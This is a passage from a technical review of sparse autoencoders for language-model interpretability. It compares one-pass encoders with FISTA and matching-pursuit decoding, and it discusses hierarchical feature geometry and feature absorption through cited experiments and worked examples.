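(k²/ln k) ln(p/k),

a result they take from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. For a million features with 100 active at once, the formulas give about 920 and 20,000 dimensions. Many language models have about 4,096 dimensions, which would be enough for a solver and far too few for a linear readout.

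Both formulas omit constant factors, so the figures are rough. In the synthetic tests, FISTA with the true dictionary became reliable at about 2k ln(p/k) dimensions, which would be 1,840 in this example, still well below 4,096. The linear bound also doesn't apply directly to a one-pass autoencoder, because it has a nonlinearity after its linear map.

### Combinations that training left out

A fixed encoder may also depend on which features occurred together in training. Suppose the features are again three vectors at 120°, and the training data contain features 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. A linear readout for feature 1 has to return 1 on D₁ and 0 on D₂. Since D₃ = −D₁ − D₂, it returns −1 on D₃. This does no harm in training, where feature 3 never occurs with feature 1. But on the new combination aD₁ + cD₃, it returns a − c instead of a. If a and c are uniform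 between 0 and 1, a classifier for "a is above 0.5" that was perfect in training is right only 62.5% of the time.

A one-pass latent with the same weights produces the same error, because ReLU cannot add c back. FISTA has no weights fitted to the training combinations, so it can still recover both features if it is given the true dictionary.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 10 active features per input. In training, the first feature occurred only with features from the first half of the list. In the held-out test, it occurred only with features from the second half. The autoencoders had seen all these features, but not in this combination. The task was to predict whether the first feature's value was above 0.5, using a logistic classifier on each method's codes. The main conditions were:

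| Condition | Source of the dictionary | Rule for the final codes |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | true directions | FISTA |
| DL-FISTA | learned with FISTA codes | FISTA |
| Autoencoder | learned with the autoencoder's codes | its own encoder |
| Frozen dictionary | taken from the autoencoder | FISTA |

DL-FISTA is classical sparse coding, which alternates between codes and dictionary, with FISTA as the solver.

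The number of features ranged from 50 to 10,000. The oracle had an MCC of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on held-out ones, and its held-out accuracy was about 0.97 at every size. The activations therefore contained enough information to recover the features. DL-FISTA did well up to about 500 features, with a held-out accuracy of 0.92 versus 0.83 for a linear probe on the raw activations. By 10,000 features its MCC had fallen to about 0.3, and it performed about equally badly on familiar and held-out combinations. The autoencoders' codes had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

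In the main swap experiment, replacing the autoencoder's encoder with FISTA hardly helped. The MCC was about 0.15 to 0.4 with either the encoder or FISTA, compared with about 0.75 to 0.95 for DL-FISTA. Starting FISTA from the autoencoder's code instead of from zero gave the same result after 100 steps, as expected for a convex problem. The autoencoder's atoms had the right lengths but the wrong directions. With 100 features, DL-FISTA's atoms had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true directions, and most of the autoencoders' atoms had lower similarity. With 5,000 features, neither method found the true directions, and similarities were around 0.2 to 0.35.

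Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the limiting factor and that the failure is "not an inference problem". Vafaii and colleagues cite the experiment to support the same conclusion.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues included MP-SAE in their study, with the same training settings as the other autoencoders. But their discussion mostly covers the autoencoders as a group and gives no separate score for MP-SAE, so the study adds little to the case for or against it.

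### Results that point back to the rule

The decoding rule matters more in the appendix results than in the main text. The main swap used FISTA with λ = 0.1, but when Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied λ, the frozen dictionaries of the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders did best at about 0.5. At that setting, with 5,000 features, the MCC rose from about 0.25 with the original encoder to 0.4 with FISTA, which is far below the oracle's 0.95 but not negligible. In the experiment on the number of features, they also report that FISTA consistently outperformed the original encoders, most of all on held-out combinations.

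TopK is a clear exception. With 100 features, it learned a good dictionary, whose atoms had an average similarity of 0.93 with the true directions, but only about half the latents it activated were the right ones. FISTA codes on this dictionary had an MCC of about 0.87, while TopK's own codes stayed at around 0.35 to 0.45 in a separate experiment with the same number of features. If the two experiments are comparable, the one-pass rule caused most of TopK's failure at this size. It's unclear how far the exception extends, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that TopK's advantage disappears with more features, but according to one of their figure captions, its similarity is above 0.9 at every size.

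The toy version with three features also suggests that the encoder is at fault. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder, it recovered the combinations it had seen in training almost perfectly, but it still mapped every activation from the held-out combination onto those familiar ones. A larger encoder can therefore overcome the restriction in O'Neill and colleagues' theorem without learning to handle new combinations.

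Tuning may partly explain why the ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries failed. Their sparsity penalty was 0.0001, a thousandth of FISTA's. At the smaller sizes they activated about 90% of all latents, so their codes were hardly sparse. In Bal's toy network, weakening the L1 penalty alone spoiled most of the recovery. A stronger penalty might have produced better dictionaries with the same one-pass rule.

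A lack of data may also explain DL-FISTA's decline beyond 500 features. The experiments used 5,000 training inputs at every size, with 10 features active per input. Each feature was therefore active about 100 times when there were 500 features, but only about five times when there were 10,000. Another experiment fixed the number of features at 100 and varied the amount of data. DL-FISTA had an MCC of about 0.5 with 100 inputs, when each feature was active about 10 times, and 0.98 with 1,000 inputs, when each was active about 100 times. The results at 5,000 and 10,000 features may therefore be due more to the size of the training set than to how well dictionary learning scales.

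More data did not help the autoencoders in the same way. With 100 features and up to 100,000 inputs, ReLU and TopK stayed at an MCC of around 0.35 to 0.45, and JumpReLU got worse.

### Probing language-model activations

In language models the true dictionary is unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the methods on eight text-classification tasks from SAEBench. They trained logistic classifiers on each method's codes and on the raw activations, using three seeds for each. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent.

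| Model | Latents | DL-FISTA | Sparse autoencoder | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 95.79 | 94.63 | 95.62 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 2,048 | 92.38 | 92.21 | 92.21 |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the TopK autoencoder on all eight tasks, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points. It beat raw activations by only 0.17 points on average and lost to them on two tasks. If the Gemma tests used 1,000 texts per task, as the Pythia tests did, that lead amounts to fewer than two texts per task. The standard errors, 0.06 for DL-FISTA and 0.04 for raw activations, measure variation between seeds but not variation from the choice of test texts.

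DL-FISTA's lead over TopK is more convincing, but it can't be attributed to the decoding rule alone, because the two methods also had different dictionaries. These tasks also don't test held-out combinations. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, no public benchmark withholds known combinations of natural-language concepts.

Other evidence from language models is mixed. On GPT-2 Small, O'Neill and colleagues trained a ReLU autoencoder, a second autoencoder with one hidden layer in its encoder, and a dictionary with no learned encoder, whose codes came from 100 solver steps per batch. In automated ratings of 500 latents from each, the median F1 was 0.83 for the autoencoder with the hidden layer and about 0.6 for the other two. The dictionary with no learned encoder thus had no advantage, although O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they trained it poorly. On Pythia-160M, Sun and colleagues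 (2026) found that partly or fully solving for each input's code made probes more selective and generally improved the results of interventions on the model, according to Vafaii and colleagues.

### Could the rule have caused the poor dictionary?

Changing the decoding rule after training leaves the dictionary unchanged, so it can't show which atoms training with the new rule would have produced. Training moves each atom in proportion to its coefficient times the residual, so wrong coefficients can push an atom away from the right direction.

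The one-pass rule can cause training to distort a dictionary that starts out perfect. With the three vectors at 120° and tied weights, the rule gives D₁ and D₂ coefficients of 0.5 on the activation D₁ + D₂. The residual is 0.5(D₁ + D₂), and the update moves D₁ by a multiple of 0.25(D₁ + D₂), which tilts it towards D₂. If features 1 and 3 occur together as often as features 1 and 2, their updates cancel this tilt. If features 1 and 3 never occur together in the training data, D₁ keeps tilting towards D₂. With FISTA and λ = 0.03, the coefficients are 0.94 and the residual is much smaller, so the update is less than a quarter as large.

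Separate encoder weights could remove this error for latent 1, but not for latent 2. Latent 2's weights would have to score 1 on D₂ and 0 on both D₁ and D₃, which is impossible because the three atoms sum to zero.

Experiments also suggest that the decoding rule affects the dictionary. When O'Neill and colleagues learned both the codes and the dictionary from the 16-feature data, adding a hidden layer to the encoder raised the dictionary's MCC by about 10%, and sparse coding raised it by a similar amount. The hidden layer changed only the rule, because the dictionary was still linear and the training objective was the same. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared autoencoders that had the same dictionary size and optimiser settings but enforced sparsity differently. The average similarity of the autoencoders' atoms to the true directions ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, though the weak penalty probably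 explains some of that range.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also used autoencoder dictionaries as starting points for DL-FISTA. With 100 features, TopK's dictionary improved from an MCC of 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds of updates, while a random dictionary started at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. Starting from the ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries saved 20 to 50 rounds, and all the starting points led to the same final score. The poor atoms therefore moved to the right directions once FISTA supplied the codes. But DL-FISTA also updates the dictionary differently from an autoencoder, so the decoding rule may not explain all of the improvement.

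These results fit the claim that changing the decoding rule after training often can't repair a bad dictionary. They don't support the broader claim that the failure is "not an inference problem". Using a better rule during training doesn't guarantee a good dictionary either, as MP-SAE's poor feature recovery in *SynthSAEBench* shows.

Separating the two causes would require training dictionaries with different rules on the same data, with the same updates and the same L0, and then decoding with each dictionary under every rule. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' comparison does not include a one-pass encoder trained on DL-FISTA's dictionary. The closest evidence is O'Neill and colleagues' small-scale test, where the decoding rule was at fault because the one-pass encoder recovered the codes less well than a per-input solver even with the true dictionary.

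## Which decoding rule preserves hierarchies of features?

Every dog is an animal, so if a network represents both as features, the animal feature should be active whenever the dog feature is. *From Flat to Hierarchical* argues that features in such hierarchies have a characteristic geometry, which one-pass autoencoders distort and matching pursuit preserves. The clearest support comes from a small artificial tree, and the evidence from real networks is indirect.

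### Near-orthogonality and conditional orthogonality

Take a tree with two parents, "animal" and "plant", in which "animal" has the children "dog" and "cat". The usual assumption behind sparse autoencoders is that all atoms are nearly orthogonal, so that |⟨Dᵢ, Dⱼ⟩| is at most some small ε for every pair. Conditional orthogonality is a different requirement. It assigns every atom i a level ℓ(i), here 1 for the parents and 2 for the children, and demands that

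⟨Dᵢ, Dⱼ⟩ = 0 whenever ℓ(i) ≠ ℓ(j).

Atoms at the same level may overlap by any amount. The following inner products meet the condition:

| | animal | plant | dog | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| plant | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

This dictionary has a coherence of 0.6, so it is far from nearly orthogonal. Conversely, a dictionary in which every pair overlaps by 0.05 is nearly orthogonal but not conditionally orthogonal, because "animal" and "dog" overlap slightly. Zero overlap between levels also requires each level to have a subspace perpendicular to those of all other levels, so in 512 dimensions the dimensions of these subspaces can add up to at most 512.

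The "dog" atom in the table holds only what distinguishes dogs from other animals, because the activation for a dog also includes the "animal" atom.

### The evidence for this geometry

The idea comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They study the last step of a language model, which compares the final activation with one vector per token to compute the probability of each next token. Adding the vector for "animal" to the activation should make animal words more likely without favouring some animals over others. If it also favoured mammals over birds, it would mix two concepts. It must therefore have the same inner product with the token vectors for "dog" and "cat", which makes it orthogonal to their difference. By similar reasoning, Park and colleagues prove that

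⟨v_animal, v_mammal − v_animal⟩ = 0,

where v is the vector for a concept. They estimated such vectors for more than 900 concepts in the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. The estimates broadly fitted the theory.

In this formula, the parent is orthogonal to the difference between child and parent, not to the child. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured both angles, representing each concept by the average activation of its members. The cosine between child and parent averaged about 0.72, while the cosine between the parent and the difference was about zero. The differences for two siblings had a cosine of about −0.30. Conditional orthogonality therefore fits only atoms that represent what a child adds to its parent,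 such as "what makes an animal a dog". *From Flat to Hierarchical* calls its definition a paraphrase of Park and colleagues' definition but leaves out the subtraction.

The orthogonality may also reveal little about what a network has learned. Park and colleagues compute inner products after whitening, a linear transformation that spreads the token vectors evenly in all directions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated their analysis with random categories, opposites such as joy and sadness, and untrained token vectors, and found similar orthogonality each time. Its abstract calls the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

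For example, let a, b and c be perpendicular token vectors of length 1, and let their average, p, be the vector for an invented category containing all three. Then ⟨p, a⟩ and ⟨p, p⟩ are both 1/3, so p is orthogonal to a − p. The category satisfies the formula even though it has no meaning.

The same arithmetic may explain part of what Shang and colleagues measured. Suppose a parent's vector is the average of n child vectors that have equal lengths and equal overlaps with one another. The parent is then orthogonal to the difference between each child and the parent, and the differences for any two siblings have a cosine of −1/(n − 1), or −0.33 for four children. The cosine of 0.72 between parent and child is more informative, because four perpendicular children would give only 0.5, so the siblings must resemble one another.

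Two further studies narrow the claim. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives hierarchical geometry from how often words appear near one another. In the word embeddings it studies, the first principal components separate the broad branches of a taxonomy and later ones separate the finer branches. Language models show the same pattern. The paper concludes that the geometry is real but needn't come from exactly orthogonal concept directions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method can't handle names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". Park and colleagues also say that they don't address a model's internal structure, whereas researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on intermediate layers. Those autoencoders also use ordinary inner products, under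 which two vectors that are orthogonal after whitening may overlap.

### From an orthogonal residual to orthogonal levels

Matching pursuit makes the residual orthogonal to the atom it has just subtracted, and *From Flat to Hierarchical* argues that this promotes conditional orthogonality in the dictionary. But an orthogonal residual doesn't constrain the angle between two atoms. Suppose the algorithm selects D₁ = (1, 0) and leaves the residual (0, 0.5). If D₂ = (0.8, 0.6) has the highest inner product with this residual, at 0.3, the algorithm selects it next, even though the inner product of D₁ and D₂ is 0.8.

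Training does discourage such pairs. Suppose the two atoms have inner product ρ, and the first subtraction leaves a residual of length s in their plane. Subtracting the second atom then leaves a squared error of ρ²s², which is 0.16 in the example. This error is zero only if the atoms are orthogonal, so gradient descent tends to push atoms that matching pursuit selects consecutively toward orthogonality. The effect is weaker in longer codes, where later steps can remove the remaining error. This effect could explain why residuals in trained MP-SAEs are often nearly orthogonal to all previously selected atoms, although no theorem guarantees it.

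The pressure also depends on which features occur together, regardless of their levels. If "French" and "legal text" are both top-level features, a French legal document activates both, so training pushes their atoms apart even though conditional orthogonality would let them overlap. "Dog" and "cat" may rarely be active on the same input, so their atoms can stay close. Training would produce orthogonal levels only if features from different levels often occurred together and features from the same level rarely did.

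The order in which matching pursuit selects features does not reveal their levels in the hierarchy, because the order depends on how strong the features are on each input, while their levels stay the same. If orthogonal atoms for "animal" and "dog" have coefficients of 1.2 and 1.6 on one input, matching pursuit selects "dog" first. On another input, "animal" may have the larger coefficient and be selected first.

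### A tree with 20 known concepts

*From Flat to Hierarchical* tests the idea on artificial data with 20 concepts in 20 dimensions. Eleven are top-level concepts, and three of these are parents with three children each. Each parent is active on 20% of inputs, and each of the other eight top-level concepts on 5%. Top-level concepts are mutually exclusive and their probabilities sum to 100%, so exactly one is active on every input. When a parent is active, each of its children has a 20% chance of being active too, and at most one is. An input therefore has one or two active concepts, with an average of 1.36. Active coefficients all follow the same normal distribution, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

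The directions start out perpendicular. The experiment then mixes each direction with those of the other concepts that share its parent (the 11 parents count as one such group), which creates overlap within levels but none between them. Two errors measure how well a trained dictionary reproduces this pattern. The flat error is the mean squared difference between the learned and true overlaps within levels, and the hierarchical error measures unwanted overlaps between levels. For example, if a child's atom becomes an equal mixture of the child and its parent, it overlaps with the parent by 0.71 instead of 0, which adds a squared error of 0.5 for that pair.

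The experiment compares MP-SAE with ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. The paper plots the median errors over ten runs and describes individual dictionaries at four levels of overlap:

| True overlap within groups | ReLU and BatchTopK | Matryoshka | MP-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | child atoms absorb their parents | separates the levels in some runs, but gives siblings negative overlaps | recovers everything |
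| 0.3 | absorption; some overlap recovered among childless parents | inconsistent; loses the overlap within levels | recovers everything |
| 0.6 | some overlap recovered, most accurately among children | loses the overlap within levels | separates the levels; recovers part of the overlap |
| 0.9 | some overlap recovered among children | poor | favours separate levels over correct overlaps |

Absorption caused large hierarchical errors in the ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders, while Matryoshka had the opposite weakness. The main text says that Matryoshka avoids absorption, but the appendix says that it does so only occasionally and counts two of its four displayed runs at zero overlap as failures. At zero overlap, ReLU and BatchTopK identified the active concepts correctly but gave a parent too small a coefficient whenever one of its children was active.

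MP-SAE was the only method to recover both kinds of structure, but the data suit it unusually well. Concepts that overlap never occur together, and concepts that occur together are exactly orthogonal. Neither parents nor children tend to have larger coefficients, so the child's is larger on about half the inputs that contain both. On those inputs, matching pursuit selects the child first, which does no harm because subtracting one of two orthogonal atoms doesn't change the other's score. MP-SAE's success here therefore doesn't depend on selecting general features before specific ones.

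Matching pursuit would decode every input exactly if it had the true dictionary, even at an overlap of 0.9. The wrong sibling would score only 90% as high as the right one, and two steps would leave no residual. Matching pursuit's poor result at this overlap must therefore come from training, possibly because a single atom pointing in the average direction of three such siblings already accounts for 93% of each one's squared length, so learning to tell them apart reduces the error very little.

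The one-pass failures also come from training. Because the 20 directions are linearly independent in 20 dimensions, encoder weights separate from the decoder's can remove all cross-talk, so a one-pass autoencoder could return the correct code for every input. Sparsity pressure may have kept it from learning that solution. The experiment held the one-pass autoencoders to an average L0 of 1.36 but let MP-SAE stop at a residual threshold. MP-SAE also had tied weights, and the others didn't. The comparison therefore changes the stopping rule and the weight tying along with the decoding rule.

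MP-SAE recovered features poorly in *SynthSAEBench*, which also has trees but has far more active features per input and slight overlap across levels. Its advantage on the small tree may require exact conditional orthogonality, very sparse inputs, or both. *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents MP-SAE as a tool for studying hierarchical and nonlinear features and doesn't claim that it is a better autoencoder in general. It warns that the method may work poorly on flat, entangled or categorical structure, and that greedy selection may be fragile under extreme noise, where the existing autoencoders also failed.

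### Overlap in the dictionary and in the code

For real networks, nobody knows the true tree, so *From Flat to Hierarchical* and Costa and colleagues measure how much atoms overlap in the whole dictionary and among the atoms selected for each input. They use the Babel function, which measures how much one atom overlaps with a group of r others in total:

μ₁(r) = max over groups S of r atoms, and over atoms j outside S, of Σ |⟨Dᵢ, Dⱼ⟩|, summed over i in S.

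With r = 1 it equals the coherence. For larger r it also detects an atom that overlaps moderately with many others. Consider the three atoms on which matching pursuit made a wrong first choice:

D₁ = (1, 0, 0), D₂ = (0, 1, 0), D₃ = (0.7, 0.7, 0.141).

D₁ and D₂ don't overlap, and each overlaps with D₃ by 0.7, so μ₁(1) is 0.7. For r = 2, D₁ and D₂ each have a total overlap of 0.7, and D₃ has a total overlap of 1.4, so μ₁(2) is 1.4.

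In the example where matching pursuit succeeded, D₁ and D₂ overlapped by 0.8 and D₃ was orthogonal to both, so μ₁(1) and μ₁(2) are both 0.8. That dictionary has slightly higher coherence but a much lower μ₁(2). The Babel score of the selected atoms can also differ from that of the whole dictionary. In this example, matching pursuit selected D₁ and D₃, whose score is 0, while TopK with tied weights selected D₁ and D₂, whose score is 0.8.

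Trained autoencoders show the same contrast. MP-SAE learned dictionaries with higher Babel scores than the one-pass methods, but the atoms it selected for an input had lower scores. This held for handwritten digits, four image models, and, in preliminary tests, a small language model trained on children's stories. One sentence in the appendix by Costa and colleagues states the reverse for image models, but it contradicts their main text and the caption of the figure it describes. Histograms for the image models also show the difference between dictionaries, with inner products between pairs of atoms clustered tightly around zero in the one-pass dictionaries and more spread out in MP-SAE's.

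The decoding rules explain much of this. A one-pass rule may count the same content twice when two atoms point in similar directions, so training discourages similar atoms. Matching pursuit avoids this, so training can leave near-duplicates in the dictionary with little penalty. *From Flat to Hierarchical* interprets the low overlap among selected atoms as conditional orthogonality, but a flat dictionary full of near-duplicates could produce the same scores. A direct test would assign concepts to levels independently, for instance with WordNet, and check whether the overlaps occur mainly within levels.

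The paper also examines how varied the combinations of latents are. Let Z be the matrix whose rows are the codes of many inputs. The entry of ZᵀZ for two latents is large when both have large coefficients on the same inputs. If λ̃ᵢ are the eigenvalues of this matrix, rescaled to add up to 1, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ λ̃ᵢ ln λ̃ᵢ).

Two eigenvalues of 0.5 give an effective rank of 2, while eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. The effective rank is therefore high when the codes vary in many directions and low when most of the variation is along a few of them.

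On image models, MP-SAE's effective rank grew steadily with the number of latents allowed, while that of the one-pass autoencoders soon levelled off. The paper interprets the growth as a sign that MP-SAE discovers modular structure in the activations. But latents that were active at random would also have a high effective rank, so the measure can't distinguish structure from noise. On the small language model, MP-SAE's effective rank instead rose to a peak and then fell. The ReLU autoencoder's effective rank declined and then levelled off, and TopK's fell slowly, then dropped sharply once the number of latents allowed exceeded the number used in training.

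### From digits to pen strokes

Costa and colleagues also looked at individual atoms in their 1,000-atom autoencoders for handwritten digits, with k = 10. They ranked each autoencoder's atoms by how often they were active and, separately, by their average coefficient. MP-SAE's most frequent atoms resembled pen strokes, while those with the largest average coefficients resembled complete, idealised digits. In the other autoencoders, the two rankings gave similar kinds of atoms, which were whole digits for ReLU and mostly strokes for JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK.

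MP-SAE tended to select the digit-like atoms first and the strokes later. For a zero with an extra stroke inside it, two atoms were enough to recover the overall shape, and the remaining steps refined the outline. The one-pass autoencoders have no selection order, so Costa and colleagues simulated one by sorting the atoms by coefficient. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU built the same zero out of many strokes, and ReLU missed the inner stroke.

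Costa and colleagues describe this as a hint of hierarchy. The features do progress from coarse to fine, which a greedy rule encourages because each step removes as much of the remaining error as one atom can. A whole digit covers more of the image than a stroke does, so the rule usually picks it first. But digits and strokes don't form a tree like the 20-concept one, where a child can occur only with its own parent, because the same curve may appear in a 3, a 5 and an 8. The experiment shows that MP-SAE can learn large shapes and small corrections in one dictionary, but not that it can recover a tree of concepts.

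### Latents shared by images and captions

CLIP places pictures and captions in a common space, so an autoencoder trained on both might be expected to learn one latent for a zebra in a photograph and for the word "zebra". One-pass autoencoders often learn separate latents for the two. *From Flat to Hierarchical* measures the separation with a modality score,

score of latent i = (mean zᵢ on images) / (mean zᵢ on images + mean zᵢ on captions).

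A latent with a mean coefficient of 0.3 on images and 0.1 on captions scores 0.75. A latent that scores near 1 is an image latent, and one that scores near 0 is a text latent.

The autoencoders trained on about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, with five latents active per input. Most scores for the one-pass methods were close to 0 or 1, while MP-SAE's scores were spread much more evenly between the two. Three other models that embed images and text together gave similar results.

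To explain this, the paper hypothesizes that early steps remove what is specific to images or to text, leaving a residual of mostly shared meaning that later steps can represent with common latents. The modality scores don't test this, because they combine all steps. Researchers could test it directly by checking whether latents selected early have scores near 0 or 1 and latents selected late have scores near 0.5.

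A score of 0.5 also doesn't prove that a latent has the same meaning in both modalities. The score compares only average coefficients, so a latent that is active on pictures of snow and on captions about trains could score 0.5. Since COCO pairs every image with its captions, a better test would check whether a latent is active on both an image and its captions more often than expected by chance.

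### Changing the geometry without changing the rule

The training objective can also shape the overlaps in a dictionary. The Matryoshka autoencoder in the tree experiment already suggests this, because it computes its codes in one pass, yet in some runs it kept parents and children apart when the ordinary one-pass autoencoders didn't. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, provide a more direct demonstration. They kept TopK as the decoding rule and added a penalty to the loss,

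λ Σ ⟨Dᵢ, Dⱼ⟩², summed over all pairs i < j,

which pushes every pair of atoms towards orthogonality.

They wanted to change one feature in a language model without disturbing others. Adding an amount δ of atom j to an activation changes its inner product with atom i by δ⟨Dᵢ, Dⱼ⟩, so reducing the overlap between atoms should reduce the side effects. They started from a published autoencoder for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and k = 20, and continued training it on mathematical problems. Comparing all pairs at every step would have taken too much computation, so they applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen atoms at a time. They then froze the dictionary, inserted the autoencoder into the model, and fine-tuned the model around it.

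The total squared overlap fell as λ increased, and accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems didn't change significantly. Miller and colleagues then tried to swap first names in 30 problems about men or boys. They identified 12 latents for male names and, in each problem, replaced the latent for one name with the latent for another. Testing all combinations took 3,960 tests. The new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers under the strongest penalty and in 62.2% without a penalty.

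Two other measures of side effects improved only slightly under the strongest penalty. One, the share of the original answer that survived in the same order, rose from 0.763 to 0.773. Under the two weaker penalties, both measures were worse than with no penalty, so less overlap didn't always mean less interference. The names didn't affect the numerical answers, so it was easier to leave the reasoning intact. Because the language model adapted to the frozen dictionary, the experiment can't show that the original model's features were nearly orthogonal.

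A penalty on overlap between all pairs of atoms wouldn't preserve a hierarchy like the one in the tree experiment. It would counteract the overlap between parents and children that absorption creates, but also push siblings apart when their true directions overlap. With a true overlap of 0.3 within each group, the correct 20-atom dictionary has 64 overlapping pairs, which add 64 × 0.3² = 5.76 to the sum. A dictionary of 20 perpendicular atoms adds nothing, so the penalty favours the wrong geometry. Penalising only pairs from different levels would avoid this, but would require knowing each atom's level in advance.

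## Why do latents merge or absorb features, and does the decoding rule change it?

In the tree experiment, the one-pass autoencoders learned child atoms that also contained their parent's direction. Latents in language-model autoencoders merge features in similar ways, mainly because training rewards codes with few active latents. The decoding rule affects how easily a merged atom can replace the general atom, but the largest measured reduction in absorption came from changing the training objective while keeping the same decoding rule.

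### Splitting, composition and absorption

Splitting replaces one general latent with several narrow ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found separate latents for tokens that start with a capital L and tokens that start with a lowercase l. They don't consider this a serious problem, because both latents are easy to find and together they cover the letter. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, are more concerned, because a dictionary with latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation lacks a concept that the language model may use.

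In composition, a single latent represents a combination of features that could occur separately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and shape, so two are active for a red triangle. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so only the "red triangle" latent is active.

In absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some inputs that have its feature. A latent may be active on every word starting with E except "Elephant", because a latent for elephants represents the "starts with E" direction for that word instead. Someone who looks only at the inputs that activate the general latent won't notice the missing word.

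Chanin and colleagues traced one such gap in a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One latent detects tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it isn't active on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" is active instead. The "short" latent's atom has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier uses to detect the letter S, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But its coefficient is about five times as large, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S when it was asked for the first letter of "short". This had no significant effect when Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's atom, so the model was using the absorbed part of the atom.

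### Taking an atom apart

If atoms are mixtures, a second autoencoder may be able to separate them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the atoms of the first instead of on activations. The first autoencoder had 49,152 atoms for GPT-2 Small, and the meta-SAE used about four of its 2,304 latents for each atom.

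It decomposed the atom of an Einstein latent into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The atom for rugby included parts for sport, Ireland and words starting with R. Absorption would produce spelling parts like these, because "Einstein" always occurs with "starts with E". Other parts look more like composition.

Leask and colleagues also found that the parts resemble the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size. When they replaced each part with the closest atom from such an autoencoder and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. So a large dictionary partly recombines what a smaller one represents separately, but it also contains new information. When they added individual latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, those without a close counterpart in the smaller one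 tended to reduce reconstruction error, while near-duplicates increased it.

The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance of the atoms, so the decomposition is incomplete. To test whether the parts were meaningful, Leask and colleagues gave a language model verbal descriptions of an atom's parts and asked which of five latents they came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. However, each part's description was based on the latents that contain the part, probably including the latent being tested, so the test was easier than it looks. The result also doesn't show that GPT-2 builds "Einstein" from these parts, because a network could have a separate Einstein direction that happens to lie near its direction for scientists.

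### Why fewer active latents means more merging

Suppose a parent feature p is present on 25% of inputs and a child feature c on 5%, always together with p. If each feature has its own latent, the two latents contribute 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 to the average L0. If the child's latent represents p + c and the parent's latent stays inactive whenever the child is present, they contribute 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The reconstruction can be equally good, and the dictionary still needs only two latents. Any limit on L0 therefore favors absorption, because the activations it saves can be used to represent other features.

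Composition also uses one fewer active latent but needs a larger dictionary. Two properties with n values each need 2n separate latents or n² combined ones, so with 20 values each, composition needs 400 latents instead of 40. This helps explain why composition becomes more common as dictionaries grow.

Chanin and colleagues prove that an L1 penalty rewards absorption too. Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length 1, and let δ between 0 and 1 be the degree of absorption. They choose the atoms

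D₁ = p, D₂ = c + δp

and the encoder vectors

w₁ = p − δc, w₂ = c.

On an input containing only p, the coefficients are 1 and 0. On an input containing both p and c, they are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is (1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c. This reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the sum of the coefficients falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1.

In the proof, D₂ grows longer as δ rises. If D₂ is rescaled to length 1, its coefficient becomes √(1 + δ²), and the sum still falls with every increase in δ, but only to 1.41. L0, the number of active latents, stays at 2 until δ reaches 1 and then drops to 1, so in this idealised case only complete absorption lowers it.

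The proof compares solutions of one form and doesn't show that training finds them. Chanin and colleagues therefore also trained small autoencoders with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When feature 1 could occur only with feature 0, the latent for feature 1 absorbed feature 0, and the latent for feature 0 learned a negative weight on feature 1. The two independent features were unaffected. A BatchTopK autoencoder trained on 12 features showed the same pattern without an L1 penalty.

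Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the parent vary, the autoencoder produced these coefficients:

| Strength of parent | Strength of child | Coefficient of parent's latent | Coefficient of child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

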